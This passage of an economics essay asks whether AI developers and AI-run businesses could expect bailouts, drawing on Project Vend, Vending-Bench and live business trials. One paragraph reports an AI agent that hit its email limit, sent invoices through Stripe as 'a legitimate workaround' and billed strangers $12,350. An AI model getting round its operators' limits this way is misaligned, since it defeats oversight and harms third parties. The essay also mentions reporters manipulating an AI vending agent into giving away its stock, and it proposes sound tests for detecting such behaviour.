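Developers are also unlikely to fail one at a time, because they share suppliers and investors. Myers West lists OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power, including $300 billion from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, which rents out data centres. These four total $610 billion, which overstates what the suppliers would lose if OpenAI failed, because they can cancel data centres they have not yet built. Their exposure is the capacity they have already built, or borrowed to build, and could not rent to anyone else.

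The industry's share of economic growth gives politicians another reason to worry. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for over 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. But rescuing a developer would not necessarily preserve that growth. If annual spending on data centres rises from $400 billion to $700 billion, it adds $300 billion to demand, but it adds nothing further if it then stays at $700 billion. A government that wanted to keep the growth would have to pay for continued expansion, which would cost far more than keeping existing companies open.

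Rivalry with China may be the strongest motive for the United States to rescue an AI developer, since a government that considers AI vital to national security will count benefits that lenders ignore. But the country needs some capable developers to compete, not every current one. If OpenAI failed, its rivals could hire its researchers and buy its equipment.

Personal access may matter too, since Kornai thought managers who knew the people in charge of the money were more likely to expect help. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his post in November 2026. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Huang was describing political support rather than money.

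Shareholders can absorb large losses without bringing down the financial system. After the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, the Nasdaq lost about 80 percent of its value. Ramzanali reports that 4,800 of an estimated 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies had disappeared by mid-2003, and the US government made no general attempt to save them. In 2008, by contrast, the government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities because banks were failing. Unlike AI developers, banks hold people's deposits and run the payment system.

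The comparison with the dot-com companies is becoming less reassuring as AI companies borrow more. Myers West cites a forecast that new AI-related debt would exceed $500 billion in 2026. Some of the money comes from private credit funds, which invest for pension savers and life insurers. Ramzanali argues that large losses could threaten the solvency of such lenders, as happened in 2008.

A government might rescue AI developers' lenders and let the developers fail. This would not help the developers' managers, but it could still cause overinvestment if lenders expected it. As in Krugman's account of Asian finance companies, creditors who feel safe have little reason to ask what a borrower is building.

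A rescue would also be unpopular with both parties' voters. Quartz noted that the White House and the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez both opposed one. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) attacks the idea from the right, recalling the anger at the 2008 bank bailouts. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that Democrats could win lasting support by refusing a bailout.

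In November the Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. Such a pledge can make a rescue politically harder, though it can't change what the rescue would save. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a politician who finds it harder to get money from the Treasury will settle for a smaller transfer. The pledge would probably matter most if a single developer were failing, since few politicians kept to their principles about bailouts once the banks began to fail in 2008.

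These arguments suggest that a developer failing alone could not count on a federal rescue. Help is more likely if the whole industry fails and brings down insurers or banks. Even then, a government could keep the useful assets running without rescuing the companies. Ramzanali proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public computing service, which would leave the developers' shareholders with their losses.

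### How expected rescue would show

AI companies' heavy spending does not by itself show that they expect help. Ramzanali puts the planned investment of five large technology companies in 2026 at about $700 billion, and cites an estimate that the industry needs $650 billion in annual revenue to justify its building plans. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $17 billion in 2025. But by July 2026 their revenue was running at $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). With growth that fast, companies may invest heavily because they expect to earn the money back. Even if they are wrong, or are each hoping to win the same customers, they may not be expecting a rescue.

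Borrowing costs would be more informative. Suppose lenders would charge 3 percentage points of extra interest on a data-centre loan if they saw no chance of a government rescue. If Friar's remark had raised their estimate of that chance from 10 to 30 percent, the extra interest would have fallen from 2.7 to 2.1 points, and Sacks's reply should have pushed it back up. Researchers could look for such movements in the bond yields of OpenAI's suppliers, comparing them with the yields of similar companies that have little to do with AI. A lasting gap between the two groups would be harder to interpret, because a guarantee from Nvidia lowers interest rates just as an expected government rescue does.

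Some evidence suggests that lenders don't regard a rescue as certain. Myers West reports that a growing number of investors are buying credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's default, to protect against losses on AI. They would not pay for this if they were sure that the government would cover the loss. Lenders to the Ohio campus would also have had less use for Nvidia's guarantee if they had been sure of a rescue. But both facts are consistent with lenders expecting a modest chance of rescue, and investors who buy insurance may be more pessimistic than the rest.

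Contract terms and lenders' statements could help show whether lenders to AI developers are relying on government support. After the first default by a Chinese state firm, buyers of other state firms' bonds demanded stricter protection. If lenders to AI developers relaxed their conditions after each sign of government support, that would suggest they were relying on it. Rating agencies also state how much government support adds to their ratings of banks and state-owned firms. If an agency began to do this for a private AI developer, it would be stating explicitly that it saw an implicit government guarantee.

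Even clear evidence that companies could borrow more cheaply would not show that they built more because of it. The best test would be to track their investment after an unexpected refusal of government support. Sacks's refusal of a federal backstop may offer such a test, especially among smaller companies that rent out data centres and depend on borrowed money. Spending by the largest companies did not fall afterwards. Myers West reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent 71 percent more on data centres in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. However, they can pay for much of their investment from their own revenue, so they had the least reason to care about a backstop.

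## Whether AI-run organizations could escape budget discipline

A model developer may rescue the businesses that run on its models even if it can't count on a government to rescue it. In an AI-run organization, an AI system buys supplies, sets prices and decides whether to expand, as the managers in Kornai's account do. Several companies have let AI systems run small businesses, but none of the experiments described below was designed to test whether a system spends more when it expects help. The argument that such organizations could have soft budget constraints is therefore mainly inferred from older cases with human managers.

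An AI system counts as expecting rescue here if the prospect of help changes what it spends, even if it has no hopes or beliefs like a person's.

### Three arrangements

Kornai's argument applies only if a rescuer is able and willing to pay, the manager expects the payment, and the manager has a reason to want more money. How easily an AI-run organization meets these conditions depends on who backs it financially.

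| | Public enterprise backed by a state | Firm backed by its model developer | Firm with a fixed prepaid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cover a deficit? | A ministry, the treasury or a state bank | The developer, with loans, cheap computing power or patience over unpaid bills | The owner, by adding money |
| Why would they? | To keep a service running or hide a bad decision | To protect old loans, future sales or its reputation | To save a half-finished product |
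| Could the AI system come to expect it? | Yes, from its own records or from news of other rescues | Yes, from its billing history | Only if the owner has added money before, or seems likely to |
| Does it have a goal that more money serves? | Yes, if its instructions reward output or better service | Yes, if they reward profit or growth | Yes, on the same condition, but it can't spend more than the balance |

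An AI system running a city's buses might spend 60 million a year when fares and an agreed subsidy bring in only 50 million. Judging by Hungary's hospitals and Eskom, the city would probably pay the extra 10 million rather than leave passengers stranded. The officials who chose the system would also have a reason to hide its failure, like the officials in Bai and Wang's model.

Some of the older political motives for subsidizing firms would be weaker. Politicians in Shleifer and Vishny's model pay firms to keep surplus workers, and an AI-run bus company might have few workers. The city could also find it easier to distinguish losses caused by policy burdens from losses caused by bad management. If the company attributed its losses to unprofitable routes that the city made it serve, the city could run the same AI system in a simulation without those routes and compare the results. Nobody could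 do that with a human manager, although the comparison would be only as reliable as the simulation.

The city could also replace the system quickly. The refinancing model applies best when only the manager who started a project can finish it, but a different AI model could take over the records and complete a half-built depot. However, the threat of replacement deters bad proposals only if the system's goal gives it a reason to avoid being replaced, and a replacement with the same instructions might propose the same depot. Changing the instructions would be a better remedy. Hungarian ministries had no equivalent way to change their managers' ambitions.

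A developer that supplies both the model and the computing power can rescue a firm more cheaply than a bank can. Suppose an AI-run firm already owes its developer $50,000. The firm needs computing power with a list price of $20,000 to finish a product, after which it could repay $15,000. A bank that lent the $20,000 would lose $5,000. But if the developer has idle machines and can supply the computing power at a cost of $8,000, it gains $7,000. If its machines were busy, the developer would refuse, because it would give up $20,000 in sales to other customers.

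Developers short of cash are also less able to be generous. AI Founders (2026), a trade newsletter, reported in November that flat-rate subscriptions were turning into capped allowances of tokens, the small units of text by which developers measure use. It linked this change to developers' need for money, noting that Anthropic still spent more than it earned after its revenue grew twelvefold. If the change lasts, it should harden budget constraints for firms that depend on these models. A developer whose own lenders expected a government rescue could be more lenient.

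The developer may also share the firm's interest in growth, as Kornai's steel officials did, because a bigger firm buys more computing power. The same company could then write the system's default instructions, sell it supplies and decide whether to forgive its debts.

A prepaid account comes closest to a hard constraint. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an AI system has a prepaid card with $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. The card declines any payment that exceeds the balance, but its owner can add money. If another $40 would finish a product worth $60, the owner gains $20 by reloading the card. The owner therefore still has a commitment problem, even though the software enforces the limit.

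A prepaid account also limits the owner's losses but does not prevent bad projects. Suppose the system could spend its $100 on a venture with a 0.5 percent chance of bringing in $10,000. The venture returns only $50 on average, but a system that optimizes only for reaching the target might choose it over a safe project that returns $120. The account's main advantage is that the owner can lose at most $100.

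### Learning to expect a rescue

Past top-ups could affect whether an AI system takes on the project that costs 100 and returns either 150 or 20. The project loses 15 on average, but it pays off for the firm once the chance of rescue exceeds 0.375. Suppose the system has overspent eight times and its backer covered the loss three times. If the system estimates the chance of rescue from that record, it gets exactly 0.375, and the firm would expect to break even.

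If the backer covers the next overspend, the estimate rises to four out of nine, or 0.44, and the firm accepts the project because it expects to gain about 2.8. If the backer refuses, the estimate falls to 0.33, and the firm turns the project down because it expects to lose about 1.7. A single payment can therefore determine whether the system takes on a project that loses the firm and its backer a combined 15.

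This calculation assumes that the system learns by counting past cases, weights them equally and treats the next overspend as similar to them. Other reasonable methods give different estimates. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary rescue and one imaginary refusal to the record, gives 0.4, so the system would already accept. If the three rescues all came in the last four cases and the system ignored anything older, its estimate would be 0.75.

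It also assumes that the system can remember what happened, and some current systems remember little. The one in Running Unattended keeps only a set of text files between sessions, so it would learn from a top-up only if it had recorded it there. But if a thousand firms ran on the same model and shared their records, a rescue of one could raise the estimates of all the others almost immediately. Hungarian managers also learned from their neighbours' rescues, but presumably more slowly.

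The system's instructions matter as much as what it learns. The threshold of 0.375 applies to a system that maximizes its own firm's expected balance and ignores the backer's losses. If the system is also instructed to value the firm's size at 5, the threshold falls to 0.25, and a rescue rate of three in eight exceeds it. If the system is instead instructed to count the backer's losses as the firm's own, the project loses 15 whoever pays, and the system should refuse it even when rescue is certain. A system that reliably follows a rule against exceeding its budget would also refuse a project that might overspend.

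### Project Vend and Vending-Bench

The best-known experiments began with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how its model Claude ran the shop for about a month in 2025, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs charged an hourly fee for physical work such as restocking. Claude was told that the business would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

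The shop Claude ran lost money. Claude gave discounts to many customers who asked for them and ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The shop's value fell most steeply after it bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss. These look like mistakes rather than effects of a soft budget constraint. A firm that expects to be rescued has a reason to gamble on projects that might make a profit, but selling cubes below cost had no chance of making one.

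Anthropic kept the shop open. Its second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes how it switched to newer models, supplied better tools and opened machines in New York and London before the business could reliably make a profit. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic was paying for research, and it added the new machines because staff in those offices wanted them, not because the AI shopkeeper had demanded them. From outside, though, these decisions would look like a rescue followed by expansion.

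Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI "chief executive" to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A system that learned from these decisions would expect approval about 89 percent of the time. The requests concerned customers' refunds and credits rather than the shop's own deficits. Still, the approvals suggest that an AI rescuer would not automatically be stricter than a human one, especially if, as here, it runs on the same model as the manager it supervises.

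AI systems have done much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The model owes a fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it misses more than ten payments in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The leading models can therefore multiply a small sum under a hard budget constraint, at least when the customers are simulated.

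### Businesses with real customers

Real customers have been harder to win. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and, according to Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 120 eggs for a café without a stove.

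Andon Labs gave an AI manager $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, according to *World's first AI store manager*. By September the shop had hardly any customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In the latest trial, models chose their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon averaged a loss of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but spent little, and had the smallest average loss, at $89.

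Bottleneck Labs runs similar trials. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it gave an AI system an existing phone app to manage for a day. It then gave seven models their own bank accounts for three days in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The table lists these results with the others.

| Experiment | Starting money | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 (simulated) | $500 | One year | Best model averaged $15,515 at the end |
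| Stockholm café | $21,000 | From April 2026 | Still unprofitable in November |
| San Francisco shop | $100,000 | From April 2026 | Losing money in September |
| Phone app | $350 | 24 hours | No new revenue, $250.50 left |
| Seven new businesses | $300 each | 72 hours | No revenue from customers, $1,740 of $2,100 left |
| Fifteen new businesses | $1,000 each | 77 hours | All lost money, $183 on average |
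| Running Unattended | $100 | First two weeks of 60 days | No revenue, nothing spent |

These results are weak evidence of how AI systems behave when money runs out, because few of the businesses came close. The largest loss among the 15 was $503, half the starting money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Slashdot reports that an AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did go bankrupt, after reporters talked the AI into giving away its entire stock.

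The Stockholm café is a more interesting case because it was still open in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. The café also has to pay for staff and food, so it has probably needed more than its original $21,000. Even if Andon Labs added money, that wouldn't show that Mona expected it or ordered more because of it.

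### Who paid for the computing power

In several of these experiments, somebody else paid to run the AI system. The seven systems in Bottleneck Labs' second trial spent about $360 from their accounts but used about $2,800 worth of model time, or $400 each, which was more than the $300 each had available. If they had paid for that use, they would together have ended about $1,060 in debt instead of keeping $1,740.

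The phone-app trial seems to have worked the same way. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447, but only $99.50 left the system's accounts. Most of the rest was probably the cost of running the model, for which the system had unlimited tokens. In *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026), Running Unattended reports that its system spent none of its $100 in two weeks, although it completed 52 work sessions. Here too, the owner presumably paid for the sessions separately.

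Giving an AI system free computing power is reasonable in an experiment, and a fixed grant wouldn't soften the budget constraint. An unlimited grant would, because the system would face a hard constraint on goods it pays for, such as gloves, but none on its own computing. If computing power were a firm's main expense, a strict limit on its bank account would then leave most of its spending without a limit.

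### How to test for expected rescue

The instructions in two of the experiments ruled out financial rescue. Vending-Bench 2 told the models they would get no additional help or support, and Project Vend warned of bankruptcy. The trial with 15 businesses allowed no human help, yet GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for it. The requests seem to have been about tasks the system would not or could not do, so they are poor evidence that it expected financial help.

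Researchers could test the expectation by giving copies of one system the same accounts and the same project, but different histories. The project would cost 100 and be equally likely to return 150 or 20. The backer would have covered two of the last eight overspends in one group's history and four in the other's. If the system estimates its chance of rescue from those counts and maximizes its own balance, the first group should expect to lose 5 and refuse the project, while the second should expect to gain 5 and accept it.

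Researchers could use further groups to separate the effects of expectations and goals. If told to count the backer's losses, both groups should refuse. The researchers could also announce that the backer will never pay again. If the group with four past rescues still accepted, that would suggest the system disbelieved the announcement, much as Hungarian managers disbelieved their ministers' warnings. Economists could never run this experiment on human managers, because no two have identical experience.

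### Spending limits and hidden support

The best reason to think that AI-run organizations would have harder budgets than Hungarian firms is that software can block a payment before it is made. A ministry often learned of an overrun only after the builders had poured the concrete. In Project Vend's second phase, the shopkeeper had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. A developer can also cut off computing power automatically when a firm reaches its limit.

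Software can also record much more than accounts do. Bottleneck Labs saved every message and action in its second trial, along with the models' written reasoning. Kornai and Matits had only balance sheets, but a backer with such records could search them for plans that depend on a future top-up. The search could miss some cases, since a system may act on an expectation it never writes down.

However, a limit works only on the channel it covers. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 reached its limit on outgoing emails in that trial, it began to send invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails customers itself. It described Stripe as "a legitimate workaround". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices, but by then the system had billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. This limit was on messages rather than money, but firms in Eastern Europe similarly replaced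 subsidies with unpaid taxes and bills. A firm with a strict cash limit might run up unpaid bills instead.

Complete records can also hide support if the prices in them are artificial. Suppose a firm earns $50,000 and pays its developer $30,000 for computing power that would cost other customers $100,000. Its accounts show a profit of $20,000, but it would lose $50,000 at the ordinary price. No transaction in the log looks like a rescue. To detect the support, an auditor would have to know what similar customers pay and whether the price fell because the firm was in trouble.

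If people rely on an AI-run clinic or payment system as South Africans rely on Eskom, its backer has a further reason to provide more money rather than let it shut down. But dependence doesn't guarantee rescue. Character.ai, a human-run company whose users talk to AI companions, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 as it faced high computing costs, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Its users could still keep the service, since Chapter 11 usually lets a firm operate while it reorganizes its debts.

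A backer may also value the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Labs' San Francisco shop except to market the company. If so, the shop's losses are partly an advertising expense. The budget constraint would still be hard if Andon Labs had set a limit on what it would spend for publicity and would close the shop if it exceeded that limit.

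Software therefore hardens the budget most in the prepaid arrangement, if the account also covers computing power and the owner can't easily add money to it. In the other two, software stops the AI system from overspending, but the state or developer that sets the limit can still raise it and would gain by doing so.

### Goals that growth serves

An AI system running an organization might not overinvest even if it expected a rescue, because it may lack the motives behind the expansion drive Kornai described. Nobody has shown that an AI system cares about prestige, power or salary.

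But a system can overinvest without preferring a larger firm. In the earlier example, a system whose only goal is to increase its firm's balance accepts a bad project once rescue is likely enough.

Goals that mention neither profit nor growth can have a similar effect. Suppose the bus system's instructions are to minimize cancelled journeys. The first spare bus prevents 100 cancellations a year and the tenth prevents one. If the system doesn't have to count the cost, it will ask for the tenth bus, and then an eleventh. This demand is a form of investment hunger, even though the system has no wish to run a large company.

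The objection is right that some such goal is necessary. A system whose task is to run a fixed timetable as cheaply as possible has no reason to request an extra depot, however generous the city. Anthropic suggests that more capable and autonomous systems may themselves have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight. If that happened, a modest task might not limit a system's demands, but the business experiments don't show it happening.

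Instructions to grow can lead to waste even when the account is limited and no rescue is involved. In the phone-app trial, the system was told to "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Unable to advertise in the usual ways, it spent $99.50 on 50 paid testers, who were given an incentive to buy the app. It also changed the price six times in the final 12 hours and ended by making the app free. The number of users rose from 61 to 66.

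AI systems told to make money have often been cautious. GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, and most of the seven systems in Bottleneck Labs' second trial chose to sleep most of the time. This is some evidence against a built-in drive to expand. But these systems had fixed accounts and no history of top-ups, and Kornai's theory also predicts restraint under those conditions. The comparison with the phone app also wasn't controlled, because the models and businesses differed.

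The drive to expand could also come from the people around the AI system. An official who wants a larger bus network can include that goal in the system's instructions, and a developer that sells computing power may prefer a customer that uses more of it. By analogy with the socialist firms, the system would not then need ambition of its own to submit proposals its superiors were keen to approve.

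### Signs of a soft constraint

To judge whether an AI-run organization has a soft budget constraint, an outsider could look for some of the same signs as in ordinary firms and a few specific to AI, though all of them could also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Why it may indicate softness | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated top-ups | The backer covers each overspend | The backer planned to release the money in stages |
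| Unpaid compute bills | The developer keeps a failing firm running | The firm disputes the bill or has ordinary credit terms |
| Unusually cheap computing power | The developer hides a subsidy in the price | The firm buys in bulk or uses machines at quiet times |
| Growth unrelated to earnings | Losses don't slow expansion | A new firm is investing before its first sales |
| Rising compute bills without more revenue | The system uses more because others will pay | The firm is testing a product or doing more of its work with AI |

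Compute bills are especially easy to misread because prices and use are both changing quickly. *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* (Stan, 2026) describes large companies struggling with this combination. A company whose price per token falls by 98 percent while its bill triples is using 150 times as many tokens (3 ÷ 0.02). Such growth could be wasteful, but it has also occurred at companies that pay their own bills.

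Timing can help distinguish rescues from planned funding and bulk discounts. Planned funding arrives on an agreed date or when the firm reaches a milestone, while a rescue follows an overspend and increases with its size. A bulk discount applies from the start, while a disguised rescue is more likely to begin when the firm can't pay. Project Vend's expansion to New York and London would count as growth unrelated to earnings, but a record of who proposed it and why would show that the AI shopkeeper was not at fault.

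The most convincing sign that a system is counting on rescue would be that it starts accepting projects with an expected loss after a few top-ups from its backer, and stops after a refusal. The backer could check by asking the system to evaluate the same project twice, once with a record of past top-ups and once without.
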